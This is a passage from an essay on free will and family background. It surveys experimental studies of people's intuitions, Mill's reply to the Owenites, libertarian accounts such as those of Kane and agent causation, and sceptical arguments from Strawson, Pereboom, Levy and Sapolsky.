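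Older studies used scenarios that come closer to the argument from family background. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews them. In one, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature and the state of the world 20 years before Jeremy's birth that he will rob a bank. Most participants thought the scenario was impossible. When asked to imagine it anyway, 83% said that Jeremy was to blame, and in another version 88% said that he deserved praise for saving a child. A second scenario describes identical twins in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Selfish parents adopt Fred, who comes to value money above everything, while kindly parents adopt Barney, who comes to value honesty. 60% of participants said that Fred deserved blame for doing something wrong, and 64% said that Barney deserved praise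 for doing something right.

People's judgments about responsibility depend heavily on how the question is worded. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a "Universe A" in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, more than four in five people said no. But when they asked about a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72% said he was fully responsible. A later analysis of many studies confirmed that people answer general questions differently from questions about particular people, but found that strong emotions explain little of the difference.

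Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, gave 1,296 participants either the supercomputer story or one about a universe that repeats itself exactly. Half of the people who read about a particular act put the chance that the person or robot in the story would do something else above zero. According to Inarimori and colleagues, 79% of those who read such stories gave answers that fit compatibilism, but only 27% did so and also put the chance of acting otherwise at zero. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* similarly reports that people's judgements largely favoured incompatibilism once the study drew their attention to the difference between being able to act differently if things had been different and being able to do so with everything the same.

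Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, reply that the tests of understanding are unreliable. In a 2023 study by Nadelhoffer's group, 57% of participants seemed to think that a person in a deterministic world could have acted differently with everything the same, and 90% seemed to think that he would have done the same thing no matter what. These beliefs contradict each other, yet at least 47% of participants must have expressed both (57 + 90 − 100). They more likely misread the questions than held both beliefs.

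Cova and Martinez used a plainer test, asking people to imagine a time traveller who goes back hundreds of times to watch the same decision in Universe A without interfering. In a study with 296 participants, over 80% correctly answered that the decision would always be the same. Yet about half of those who read about a bank robber blamed him, and 81% of those who read about a man saving a child praised him. In each group, fewer than one in five scored above the midpoint on a scale of belief in free will in that universe. Many people therefore seem willing to praise or blame someone but not to say that he has free will.

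In these studies, most people call a perfectly predictable person responsible when they read about a particular act. The results differ on how many would do so with determinism clearly in mind. The result about prediction is more relevant to the argument from family background, since nobody can forecast lives from parental income nearly as accurately as Jill's scanner forecasts her choices. Someone who thinks that Jill votes freely has no reason to think that a rank slope of 0.34 makes Dana unfree. Most people could be wrong about free will, but these results count against the common assumption that everybody already sees prediction and freedom as opposites.

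### Being caused and being controlled

People's sharp reaction to manipulation fits a distinction Daniel Dennett made throughout his career between being caused and being controlled. He compared a boulder rolling down a mountain with a skier going down the same slope. In a deterministic world, earlier events fully determine both paths. But nothing controls the boulder, which goes wherever the bumps send it, while the skier watches the ground ahead and turns to get where she wants to go. If she hits ice and loses her balance, she loses control, even though her path was just as determined before the ice as after it.

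For Dennett, control requires an agent that wants a certain result, keeps track of what is happening and makes corrections. The past doesn't control Dana, because it can't notice that she is about to apply and then stop her. The scientists who alter Jill's vote can intervene in this way, and so can a father who threatens to throw his daughter out whenever she mentions college. He controls part of her life, and he reduces her freedom in a way that a low family income by itself does not. A low income can still harm her greatly by removing options or making them expensive, and severe hardship may damage the abilities that control depends on.

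When people talk about upbringing, they often go from "her background shaped what she wanted" to "her background controlled her". The second phrase makes it sound as if somebody else made her decision, though in most cases nobody else did.

An incompatibilist can accept that the past is not an agent controlling Dana and still object to blaming her. Dana's wants and her way of weighing them came from a process she did not control, so the incompatibilist thinks it is unfair to blame her for the results. A thermostat also tracks the temperature and makes corrections, but nobody blames it for a cold room. Dennett would answer that people, unlike thermostats, can question their goals, learn from criticism and plan years ahead, and he thought these abilities were all the control we need to be responsible. He also preferred to justify blame and punishment partly by what they do for people who know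 the rules and can follow them. Sceptics most strongly dispute that this amounts to deserving blame in the basic sense, just for having knowingly done wrong.

### Mill and the followers of Robert Owen

Even if Dana freely decides about a form, she may feel that she can't change the kind of person she is. Robert Owen, a Welsh cotton manufacturer and social reformer who set up schools for his workers' children, taught that a person's character "is formed for him, and not by him". Owen meant this as an argument for better schools and kinder laws, but it can also sound like a reason not to try to change oneself.

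Mill himself recalled in his *Autobiography* that during periods of depression he felt like "the helpless slave of antecedent circumstances". As a determinist, he agreed with Owen's followers that every human action has causes, so he couldn't escape this feeling by denying that. He answers it in Book VI of *A System of Logic* by arguing with an Owenite.

The Owenite argues that because our education and circumstances have formed our characters, wishing to be different is useless. Mill calls this "a grand error" because a person's own desire to change is one of the circumstances that form his character, and by no means the weakest. We can't shape our character just by willing it, but neither could the people who brought us up. They had to use means, such as schools and rules, and we can use means too. A student who always leaves things to the last minute can't become punctual by tomorrow just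 by deciding to, but she can arrange to study at the library every Tuesday with a friend who will complain if she doesn't turn up. Mill concludes that we are as able to make our own character, if we want to, as other people are to make it for us.

The Owenite replies that the phrase "if we will" is enough to prove his point, because circumstances also determine whether we will want to change. The student, for example, did not choose to have a friend who embarrassed her into wanting it.

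"Most true", Mill answers, and adds that the Owenite can't be refuted if he stops there. The wish to improve does come from outside our control, usually from painful experience of our faults or from admiration awakened by chance. But thinking that we can't change our character is different from thinking that we won't change it unless we want to. Only the first thought is discouraging, and only to people who already want to change. These people have the one thing that the Owenite says they needed luck to get. If they conclude that trying is useless, they are mistaken, because their wish to change is a cause of change and is already at work.

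Mill blamed the mistake on the word "necessity". We use it for deaths from lack of air, which nothing can prevent while the air is missing. Poison also causes death, but an antidote will sometimes save the victim, so nobody calls those deaths necessary. He thought the causes of human action are nearly always like poison, since other causes can counteract them. The Michigan letter, for example, counteracted part of the effect of a poor background.

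The Owenite is right about where the wish to change one's character comes from. Nobody creates their own character from nothing, and Mill never says otherwise. If people can deserve blame only for what they are ultimately the source of, Mill has no defence, and a modern sceptic can adopt the Owenite's position unchanged.

Mill is right that the wish to improve one's life can help bring the improvement about. When the student starts going to the library, her decision is part of the reason her grades rise, whatever gave her the idea. Step 5 of the argument from family background says that people don't freely choose whether to improve their lives. Readers often take this to mean that deciding to improve makes no difference, but nothing in Owen's doctrine supports that conclusion.

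Mill's claim has limits, several of which he admits. He says we can reshape our habits only when they are "not too inveterate", and that someone who has tried to change and failed is to that extent not free. The evidence that mindset courses improve grades only slightly, if at all, suggests that a new belief about effort won't often be enough by itself. Mill advised changing one's surroundings, which may be harder for students from poorer homes.

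Mill says much less about people who never wish to form their own characters. He remarks that what they believe about their ability to do so makes no difference to them. That is true of their own state of mind, but the rest of us still have to decide how to treat them. By Mill's account, the wish tends to come from painful experience or from admiration for someone, and a boy who has never met an adult with a job he would like has had fewer chances to acquire it than a surgeon's son. If that boy never tries to improve his prospects, it is because he lacks the wish, not because he holds a false belief about what effort can achieve, and Mill gives no reason to think he deserves to end up poorer.

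## Libertarian free will and stable odds

Mill thought that causes settle every choice, including the choice to improve one's life. Libertarians think that causes leave some choices open. They can accept step 4 of the argument from family background, that no one freely chooses what unchosen factors fix, because they reject step 2, that such factors fix every choice. But background gives fairly reliable odds for large groups, and libertarians have to explain how undetermined choices could follow odds at all.

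### Reasons that incline

The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz (1646–1716) held that our reasons "incline without necessitating". For example, worry about debt might incline Dana against college but still leave her able to apply.

Leibniz believed that people always follow their strongest inclination, so God can know every choice in advance. He meant by his formula only that the opposite choice would involve no contradiction, so he was not a libertarian in the modern sense. Modern libertarians keep the formula but deny that the choice is certain. In their view, Dana could still choose either way with her reasons exactly as strong as they are.

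Robert Kane worked out the best-known theory of this kind in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). He describes a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that this conflict causes indeterminacy in her brain, so that nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed. Whichever one succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who hits a glass table hard and breaks it. The man still broke the table, even though it was not determined that it would break.

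Kane calls these choices self-forming actions because each one strengthens one side of a person's character. He doesn't think all free actions are self-forming. After years of stopping to help, the woman may be unable to walk past, and Kane would still call her free because her earlier choices helped make her that way. A libertarian can therefore accept that many free actions are easy to predict.

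On this theory, family background affects which conflicts people face and how strong each side is. Dana is torn about borrowing money for college, while a surgeon's daughter may never have to think about it.

Kane's theory is "event-causal", meaning that only events, such as wanting or believing something, cause a choice. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom argues that this leaves the person out. Suppose Dana's reasons for and against applying are equally strong. Her reasons make each decision equally likely, and on Kane's theory nothing else plays any causal part. So nothing, including Dana herself, settles which decision she makes.

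Mark Balaguer, another libertarian, replies with the case of Ralph, who is torn between staying in his home town and moving to New York. When Ralph just decides to move, he does so consciously and on purpose, and nothing outside his own reasons and thinking pushes him. Balaguer thinks we couldn't ask for more control than that over a torn decision. Pereboom answers that this describes Ralph's decision without identifying anything that made him choose New York over his home town.

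### Choices caused by the person

Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke have defended a different view, called agent causation, on which a person can cause a choice directly, and her causing it can't be reduced to events inside her causing it. Clarke has since also examined such theories critically. On the agent-causal view, Dana herself settles whether to apply, even if her reasons are evenly balanced.

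Dana's reasons still matter. In O'Connor's version, they make her power to choose tend more or less strongly towards each option. In Clarke's, Dana and her reasons together cause the decision. Her upbringing may have made her fear debt more than her classmates do, which lowers the odds that she will apply, but those odds don't determine whether she does.

Pereboom accepts that agent causation is coherent and thinks it would give us the control needed for blame, but he doubts that it exists, mainly because of what he calls a "wild coincidence". Runyan quotes the argument at length in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*. It runs roughly as follows.

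1. The best physical theories suggest that laws govern everything in the brain, and these laws may be statistical. Suppose they give the brain events behind a certain kind of action a probability of 0.32.
2. Over many occasions, we should then expect those events about 32% of the time. In 10,000 independent cases, the number would very probably be between 3,100 and 3,300.
3. An agent-cause is separate from the factors that incline her. However strongly they push her towards an action, she can refuse every time.
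4. So nothing makes her free choices follow the frequency that the law predicts.
5. If they follow it anyway, the match is a coincidence too wild to believe.

If free choices matched the odds set by physical laws, it would be as if someone spent years putting red and black counters in a box as she pleased, and the proportion of red always matched the output of a machine in another building. We would suspect a connection. An agent-causalist could avoid this coincidence by saying that free choices depart from the physical laws. Pereboom considers that the better option for agent-causalists, but doesn't find it credible either.

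O'Connor suggested in 2008 that when people exercise this power, their brains may follow a special kind of law that is neither deterministic nor statistical. Runyan finds this ad hoc and points out that accepting it means giving up on reconciling agent causation with statistical laws.

Clarke's account suggests a better answer, which Jordan Baker has developed. Perhaps it is a law of nature that whenever certain reasons produce a choice, the agent produces it with them. The brain event and the agent's choice then share a single probability, so there are no separate frequencies to match. This weakens the independence in step 3, but perhaps not by much. With odds of 0.32, Dana could still refuse on any occasion, and even a hundred times in a row. That would be extremely unlikely, but she would still be able to do it, just as most people are able to throw their wallets into a river every morning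 but never do.

Runyan himself replies that a person's actions change her odds. He imagines Ellie, a pupil with a 0.32 chance of raising her hand each time she could answer a question. If the odds stayed the same, she would raise it five times running only about once in 300 tries. If answering built her confidence, and the odds rose to 0.65 after the first time and then to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.87, she would do so about one time in ten. Runyan cites experiments in which people repeatedly chose whether to move their left or right hand, and each choice affected the odds of the next. He argues that the objection requires odds that stay fixed whatever the agent does, and that nobody has shown that such odds exist.

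This may be true of Ellie, but Pereboom can restate his objection using many people. If each of 10,000 pupils in different schools has a 0.32 chance of raising her hand now, given everything she has done so far, about 3,200 hands should go up. Any change in a pupil's odds comes after she has chosen, so it can't explain the total. Runyan can still reply that no one has found laws that give pupils such odds, but that casts doubt on step 1 and doesn't explain the match.

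*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (*Mind*, 2023) offers a different reply, arguing that the objection works if the laws are deterministic but fails if they are statistical. Clarke's approach shows one way it could fail. Deterministic laws would already have settled what each pupil does, leaving her nothing to settle, while statistical laws leave each case open.

### Alice and the thousand replays

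Even if free choices can follow odds, they may seem to be a matter of luck. Van Inwagen raised this problem in 2000. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, nothing determines her choice, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before she decided and lets events run again, a thousand times. In the passage quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times, counting the original occasion. Anyone watching would come to think that the next result was a matter of chance. But the original occasion was just like the others, so its result was a matter of chance too, and it seems wrong to say that it was up to Alice.

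Laura Ekstrom objects that "chance" can mean either that nothing determined an event or that nobody controlled it, and that an event can be a matter of chance in the first sense but not the second. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* replies that her objection attributes to van Inwagen a stronger premise than he needs. Balaguer gives the same answer he gives in Ralph's case, that Ralph is the one who chooses in every replay.

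A sceptic could grant this and still ask what indeterminism adds. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on a 2025 defence of libertarianism by Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, argues that indeterminism can't make a choice any more up to the person than it would be in a deterministic world. Libertarians answer that indeterminism keeps the past from settling a choice, and that nobody could be the ultimate source of a choice the past had settled.

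In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak questions whether the replays would settle at any frequency. Van Inwagen assumed that they almost certainly would, because of the law of large numbers. But that law applies only to trials that already have a fixed probability of success, as coin tosses do. Van Inwagen was trying to establish that Alice's choice has such a probability, so he can't assume it.

Buchak gives an example of replays in which the share of lies never settles. Alice lies the first time, tells the truth the next 9 times, lies the next 90, tells the truth the next 900, and so on. The share of lies is 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100, 9% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes this impossible or even improbable. A libertarian who thinks free choices can't have a fixed chance can therefore say that Alice's choice had none. Buchak thinks current physics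 may allow this, because it isn't clear that quantum mechanics gives every human action a probability.

Schlosser defends the thought experiment against Buchak in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) are closer to Buchak's position. In *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, they argue that objective odds are incompatible with a kind of control that keeps free actions from being a matter of chance, so libertarians who want that control should reject such odds.

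Pruss (2022) offers libertarians a way to keep stable odds. Replays of Alice's choice could settle at a mixed frequency, come out the same way nearly every time, or never settle. If the first two results were both evidence against her control, the third would have to be evidence for it, because not every possible result can count against the same claim. Pruss argues that the third result would not favour control. Buchak's sequence makes this plausible, since a woman who lied 90 times and then told the truth 900 times would hardly seem more in control. If Pruss is right, a steady frequency is no evidence against control, although that doesn't explain what Alice's control consists in.

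### Why social rates are different

Pereboom means his objection to apply whether the factors that incline people are physical or social. The objection relies on a coincidence between two frequencies that could have differed, the one the laws predict and the one agents produce. Accepting that about 39% of young people from Dana's part of the income scale enrol in college doesn't by itself commit a libertarian to such a coincidence, because an enrolment rate is only a count of what people did. If they had chosen differently, the rate would have been different, so their choices don't have to match an independent figure.

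Social rates also change when people's reasons change. Letters promising free tuition more than doubled the rate at which recipients applied to the University of Michigan, without any change in the laws of physics.

Saka, in *Statistical Determinism*, claims that statistical laws, together with the facts about everyone else, fix what each person does. If a law required exactly 300 of 1,000 school leavers to apply, and 299 of Dana's 999 classmates had applied, then Dana would have to apply. But no known social rate requires an exact total, so the argument repeats the mistake of treating a rate as a quota. Even Pereboom accepts that a long run of choices could depart from 32% without strictly breaking a statistical law.

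Libertarians still have to explain why the rate varies so little from year to year. The rate can be stable even if students have different odds. If 200 of 1,000 students each have a 90% chance of applying and the other 800 each have a 15% chance, we should expect 300 applicants, or 30%, even though no student has a 30% chance.

A fairly stable total could also include choices that have no odds. Suppose that in each year's class of 1,000 students, character and circumstances make 250 certain to apply and 650 certain not to, while the other 100 are torn. Even if the torn students' choices had no odds, between 250 and 350 students would apply every year. If all 1,000 were torn, however, we would have no reason to expect 300 applicants rather than 50 or 900. A stable rate is therefore some evidence against the view that most choices are free and have no odds. It is not evidence against libertarian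 views that accept odds or that hold that choices without odds are rare.

### Pundik on predicting free acts

Amit Pundik, a legal scholar at Tel Aviv University, thinks that if free will exists, it is necessarily unpredictable. In *Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?* (2019), Pundik examines Robert Lockie's libertarian theory and argues that the theory allows us to predict a person's free acts only from that person's earlier free acts.

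His first premise is that a sound prediction depends on a causal link. The number of people who drowned in swimming pools once rose and fell with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in, but nobody should use next year's films to forecast drownings. To predict a free act, we would therefore need to know something that helps cause it.

Pundik considers four possible sources of a person's odds. The first, her moral nature, is ruled out because Lockie says that people, not their parts, determine their choices. Her reasons can't be the source either, since Lockie seems to deny that reasons are causes. An objective chance that existed separately from the person would interfere with her control. The remaining candidate is the person as a whole. But Lockie treats each person as unique, so even if someone had odds of her own, we couldn't learn them by watching other people.

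Pundik tests Lockie's theory with the example of a class of about 150 students he has never met. He is sure that none of them would torture an innocent person for $10. Lockie would call their refusal free, but on his theory Pundik should have no basis for this confidence, because he knows nothing about the students' earlier acts. Pundik himself thinks that people with no real reason to torture anyone are not exercising free will when they refuse.

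The argument doesn't show that every consistent libertarian must agree with Pundik, and he acknowledges that most libertarians think free acts have objective odds. O'Connor and Clarke hold that reasons affect those odds, which gives them a causal basis for predicting free acts. Libertarians who follow Buchak are in a weaker position, because they avoid the replay argument by denying that free choices have odds, and it is then hard to see how anyone could estimate how likely a free choice is.

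### Crime rates in court

In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik claims that his view explains a puzzling feature of criminal trials. Suppose a man is on trial for a crime involving an illegal gun, and the prosecutor wants to tell the jury that such crimes are common in the man's neighbourhood. Courts usually exclude such evidence, and many people feel it should have no part in the case, even alongside other evidence.

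Pundik explains this with the case of Stephen, who has blotches on his skin from exposure to radiation. In 80% of people, the same radiation causes an irresistible urge to attack others. A hospital could reasonably restrain him. But suppose a court uses the blotches to help prove that he committed an assault. If the radiation made him do it, he did not act freely and is not to blame. If it didn't, the blotches are irrelevant to whether he did it. Pundik thinks neighbourhood crime rates present the same dilemma. Either the neighbourhood caused a defendant's crime, in which case he wasn't free, or the rate is irrelevant to his case.

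Bloodstains are different, because the murder causes them. Pundik would also be wary of using a defendant's poverty to support a charge of theft. He argues that if poverty makes theft more likely by causing some poor people to steal, then the evidence that helps convict them also undermines their guilt.

This last case shows the argument's weakness. The radiation produces an urge that nobody could resist, but poverty usually gives people a reason to steal, and most poor people don't act on it. A cause that works by giving someone a reason can raise the odds of an act without taking away her control over it, as compatibilists and most libertarians agree. Pundik replies that courts cannot take partial influence into account, because a verdict must be guilty or not guilty. But a yes-or-no verdict can depend on a matter of degree, as when an examiner passes or fails candidates according to how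 much they know.

Courts could also have simpler reasons for excluding crime rates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in a city commits a gun crime, but in one neighbourhood the rate is 1 in 100. A man who lives there is ten times as likely to be an offender, but 99 out of 100 of his neighbours are innocent, and a jury may be too impressed by the "ten times". Pundik finds explanations like this inadequate because people accept the same inference for predictions. That doesn't seem decisive, since an inference that is wrong about most residents can still be good enough for planning police patrols, but not for convicting someone.

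Actual practice doesn't fit Pundik's theory perfectly either. British and American courts can hear about a defendant's previous convictions for child molestation. Pundik would criticise this when the convictions matter only because they point to an illness or addiction. But if the defendant committed those crimes freely, they are the only kind of evidence Pundik lets us use to predict free acts.

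### Everyday predictions

Pundik accepts that people often predict each other's behaviour successfully. If someone drinks coffee almost every morning, we can be confident that she will have some tomorrow. He concludes that her coffee-drinking is not free in the libertarian sense, although nobody forces her to drink it. He adds that this is no great loss, because it matters more to make a few important decisions freely than to choose one's breakfast freely.

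Pundik reserves freedom for torn decisions, such as when a man outside a bank has strong reasons both to rob it and to walk away. If the man is free, Pundik says, his choice has no probability, and any estimate of what he will do is as good as any other. Afterwards, we can explain the man's choice by his reasons for it, but nothing explains why he chose it over the alternative.

Some predictions of important decisions also fit this view. The Dutch forecasts of who would have a child were most accurate when researchers asked people about their plans, and forming a plan can itself be an earlier free act.

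The Michigan trial is harder for Pundik to explain. Applying to a selective college is an important decision, and many students may have been torn about it. The letters went to randomly chosen schools, so the students who got one should have been like the others in their earlier free acts. Yet they were far more likely to apply, because the letters gave them a new reason to. A forecaster could use that result to predict that a similar offer would persuade many similar students.

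Pundik could say the offer was good enough to end many students' doubts, so their reasons determined their decision and they did not apply freely. He accepts the same conclusion about a donor who has no equally strong reason to keep her money. But then a student who sees that free tuition is a good deal and applies is less free than one who can't make up her mind. Most people would think the first student had at least as much control over her decision.

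Kane can avoid this result in some cases, because he holds that an act determined by a person's settled character can still be free if her own earlier choices helped form that character. But at seventeen, Dana has had little time to make such choices, and she made all of them in a home she did not choose.

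## Free will scepticism and unchosen starting points

Dana made all her early choices in a home she did not choose. Free will sceptics think everyone is in a similar position throughout life, because we make every choice with a mind we did not create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* lists Spinoza, Schopenhauer and the American trial lawyer Clarence Darrow among earlier defenders of this view. The main modern arguments for it do not depend on income statistics.

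### Strawson's basic argument

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994) gives what he calls the basic argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, including your values and preferences.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in some respects.
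3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But you could make that choice only by relying on values and preferences you already had.
5. So you must also have chosen those earlier values, by relying on still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

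Suppose Dana decides to become less afraid of debt, reads about student loans and succeeds. She has changed herself, but only because she already cared about her future and trusted what she read. If she had worked to become that sort of person, some earlier trait must have led her to do so. Eventually we get back to a small child whose traits came from her genes and early experience.

The argument does not depend on determinism. If chance helped to form Dana's character, she wasn't responsible for the chance events either. Strawson makes this objection to Robert Kane, who thinks people form their own characters through undetermined efforts of will. Strawson asks why a person whose effort turns out well isn't merely lucky.

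Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make sense of the idea that God could justly punish some people in hell and reward others in heaven. You don't have to believe in hell to understand this, and he points out that many atheists have believed in true responsibility. He concludes that if nobody has it, punishing people for their actions is ultimately no fairer than punishing them for their hair colour.

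Critics usually reject step 2. They object that it requires people to create themselves, which nobody could do, and that we blame a thief without requiring this of him. Strawson replies that this impossibility is his point. He accepts that compatibilists can define responsibility in a way that doesn't require self-creation, but he thinks most people believe in the stronger kind. As evidence, he reports that the argument convinced almost all of his students and that only two rejected it in fifteen years.

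The students' reaction is weak evidence, because they heard the argument from a teacher who believed it. Most people in the survey about the twins Fred and Barney blamed Fred for acting on values that his genes and upbringing had given him. Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the self-creation requirement, and counts this against Strawson. Strawson's argument may also prove less than it seems to, because someone who stops believing that anyone could deserve hell can still think that a man who cheats his sister deserves her anger.

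### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's argument is about this more ordinary kind of desert, which he calls basic desert. He tries to show that people don't deserve blame in this sense if causes beyond their control guarantee what they do. Caruso (2014) quotes Pereboom's four cases. In each, a man called Plum decides to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been and guarantees that he decides to kill her.
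2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this guarantees his decision many years later.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way before he was old enough to resist, and this training guarantees his decision.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but he lives in a deterministic world.

In all four cases, Plum passes the usual compatibilist tests. He is often selfish, so the decision is in character, and he doesn't have an irresistible urge to kill. He would also have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't to blame in the first case. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum blameworthy, so he concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either.

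Some readers may suspect that the button turns Plum into a puppet, so Pereboom specifies in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that the scientists induce exactly 15 units of selfishness, the smallest amount that will lead Plum to kill White. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, 15 units would have been one too few, and he would have let White live.

The third case most resembles the argument from family background, but Pereboom stipulates that Plum's upbringing guarantees his decision. Researchers who tried to forecast teenagers' lives from thousands of facts about their childhoods found nothing close to a guarantee. A libertarian can therefore agree that Plum is blameless but deny that real people from poor or violent homes are like him, while compatibilists need a different reply.

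Some compatibilists argue that Plum is a victim in the first two cases because other people are using him, whereas nobody is using him in the fourth. This fits Dennett's point that the past causes our actions but does not control us. Pereboom answers that Plum would be equally blameless if a machine that formed by accident did the neuroscientists' work. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes a similar case. An electromagnetic storm changes a sweet-natured woman's values while she sleeps, and she wakes up and kills her neighbour. Many people would excuse her too, although nobody manipulated her.

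Another possible difference is that the storm gave the woman new values without any chance to question them, whereas children can gradually learn to question what adults teach them. That difference might excuse her and the Plum of the first case. It doesn't apply to a person whom someone designed before birth to do a certain thing at 30, because he grows up and learns to reason like anyone else.

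Other compatibilists accept that Plum may be to blame in all four cases. Michael McKenna argues that an open-minded person should be unsure whether Plum is to blame in the fourth case, so if the cases are alike, she should be unsure about the first as well. Pereboom replies that someone with an open mind about the fourth case should be willing to learn from the first. But he admits that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that compatibilists with different intuitions are not being irrational.

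The manipulation cases may not tell us much about determinism. De Marco and Cyr describe a manipulated woman who kills one of her twin neighbours. Given the same past and laws of nature, she could have killed the other twin or passed out instead. She seems no more to blame than Plum, even though her action wasn't determined. The manipulation may therefore be what excuses them both, and ordinary people haven't been through anything like it.

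### Luck and skill

Neil Levy uses luck to argue for scepticism about free will. According to Bailey's review of Levy's 2011 book *Hard Luck*, Levy distinguishes constitutive luck, which is luck in the traits that make you the kind of person you are, from present luck, which is luck at or around the moment of choice.

Compatibilists often reply to worries about constitutive luck by pointing out that adults have had years to change the traits they started with. Levy thinks luck affects those changes too. Suppose a student who always hands in work late joins a study group and becomes reliable. Perhaps he joined because he was already the sort of person who takes a bad grade seriously, which was constitutive luck. Or perhaps he was undecided until a friend happened to invite him, which was present luck. Either way, Levy argues, he lacks the control he would need to deserve credit. Levy accepts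 in *The luck problem for compatibilists* that present luck is less of a problem for compatibilists than for libertarians, but he thinks it is enough to defeat the compatibilist reply to constitutive luck.

In *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, Hill rejects both of Levy's premises, arguing that some morally significant events involve neither kind of luck and that luck doesn't always remove responsibility. Bailey suspects that Levy's standards are too high. Levy holds that a person isn't responsible at all if luck is essential to explaining why she did one thing rather than another. Suppose a woman returns a lost wallet because the money isn't hers, but might have kept it in a worse mood. By Levy's standard, she seems to deserve no credit. Bailey asks why her reasons for returning it aren't enough.

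Dennett makes a broader objection in *Elbow Room* (1984). He argues that if we count all success as good luck and all failure as bad luck, we leave no room for skill. A good basketball player can make a lucky shot, but luck doesn't explain why she scores more than a beginner over a whole season. He also thinks that luck tends to average out, and compares life to a marathon in which some runners start a few yards ahead, an advantage too small to matter by the end.

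The marathon is a poor comparison for family background because early advantages can grow. Among Swedish graduates, the sons of richer fathers pulled ahead only later in their careers. Talented children may also get better coaching, which makes them even more skilled.

Dennett's distinction between skill and luck doesn't depend on his marathon analogy, however. A surgeon may be lucky to have steady hands and parents who paid for medical school, but she is still skilled, and her patients have good reason to prefer her to an unskilled surgeon. Sceptics can agree with this, but they disagree with Dennett about whether she deserves praise for her skill when luck gave her the means to acquire it.

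### Rawls on desert

The American political philosopher John Rawls raised a similar question about income in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that nobody deserves their natural talents or starting place in society, and that even our willingness to make an effort depends partly on our family and social circumstances. Harden cites him when she describes genes as a form of luck.

Rawls was not a free will sceptic. He argued that a just society shouldn't try to distribute income according to what people morally deserve, but he thought people are entitled to whatever fair rules promise them. If a hospital offers a surgeon a salary and she does the work, she has a right to the money. But she can't complain that the rules are unjust merely because they don't reward her talent as highly as she would like.

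Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that people can deserve things because of qualities they did nothing to deserve. A swimmer might win a race because she has long arms and trained hard. She did nothing to deserve her long arms, but it seems odd to say that she therefore doesn't deserve the medal. Michael Zuckert argued in 1981 that if we had to deserve every quality that makes us deserve something, nobody could deserve anything, whatever they did. Tracing those qualities back would eventually lead to something we were simply given, such as life itself, and nobody deserves to have been born.

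This is a strong objection to the view that undeserved talent is enough to disprove desert. A sceptic can answer that people need control over the basis of their desert, even if they needn't deserve that basis. The sceptic can also point out that the rules of swimming explain why the fastest swimmer should get the medal, but we need a stronger reason to say that someone deserves to suffer in prison. Critics will reply that the demand for control leads back to Strawson's endless series of choices.

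### How sceptics use social data

Gregg Caruso, an American philosopher who shares most of Pereboom's views, relies more on social research. In *Public Health and Safety*, Caruso (2017) examines how social inequality affects health and crime, how poverty affects brain development, and how often offenders already have medical conditions, especially mental ones. He argues that governments should do more to prevent crime by changing the conditions that lead to it. People who believe in deserved punishment could also support much of this.

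Robert Sapolsky uses similar evidence in *Determined* (2023). In the University of Chicago's podcast *Do we really have free will?* (2023), he describes a questionnaire that scores childhood adversity from 0 to 10, with points for experiences such as physical abuse or having a family member in prison. He says that each extra point raises the chance of antisocial violence in early adulthood by about 35%, with similar increases for drug problems and teenage pregnancy.

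If 5% of young adults with a score of 0 have been violent, and each extra point multiplies the risk by 1.35, then the risk at a score of 4 is 5% × 1.35⁴, or about 17%. That is more than triple the risk at a score of 0, but about five in six people with a score of 4 would not have been violent. The link between score and violence is also a correlation, so factors that often accompany adversity, such as genes or a dangerous neighbourhood, may explain part of it. Sapolsky could accept this, since people don't choose those factors either.

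Many people accept that talent is a matter of luck but still give themselves credit for hard work. Sapolsky replies in *Is Free Will a Myth?* that self-discipline depends on the prefrontal cortex, and that stress, hormones and conditions in the womb all affect this part of the brain. His example of the graduate and the garbage collector came from his son's graduation, where it bothered him that we treat people so differently because of things they couldn't control and then tell ourselves that they deserve it.

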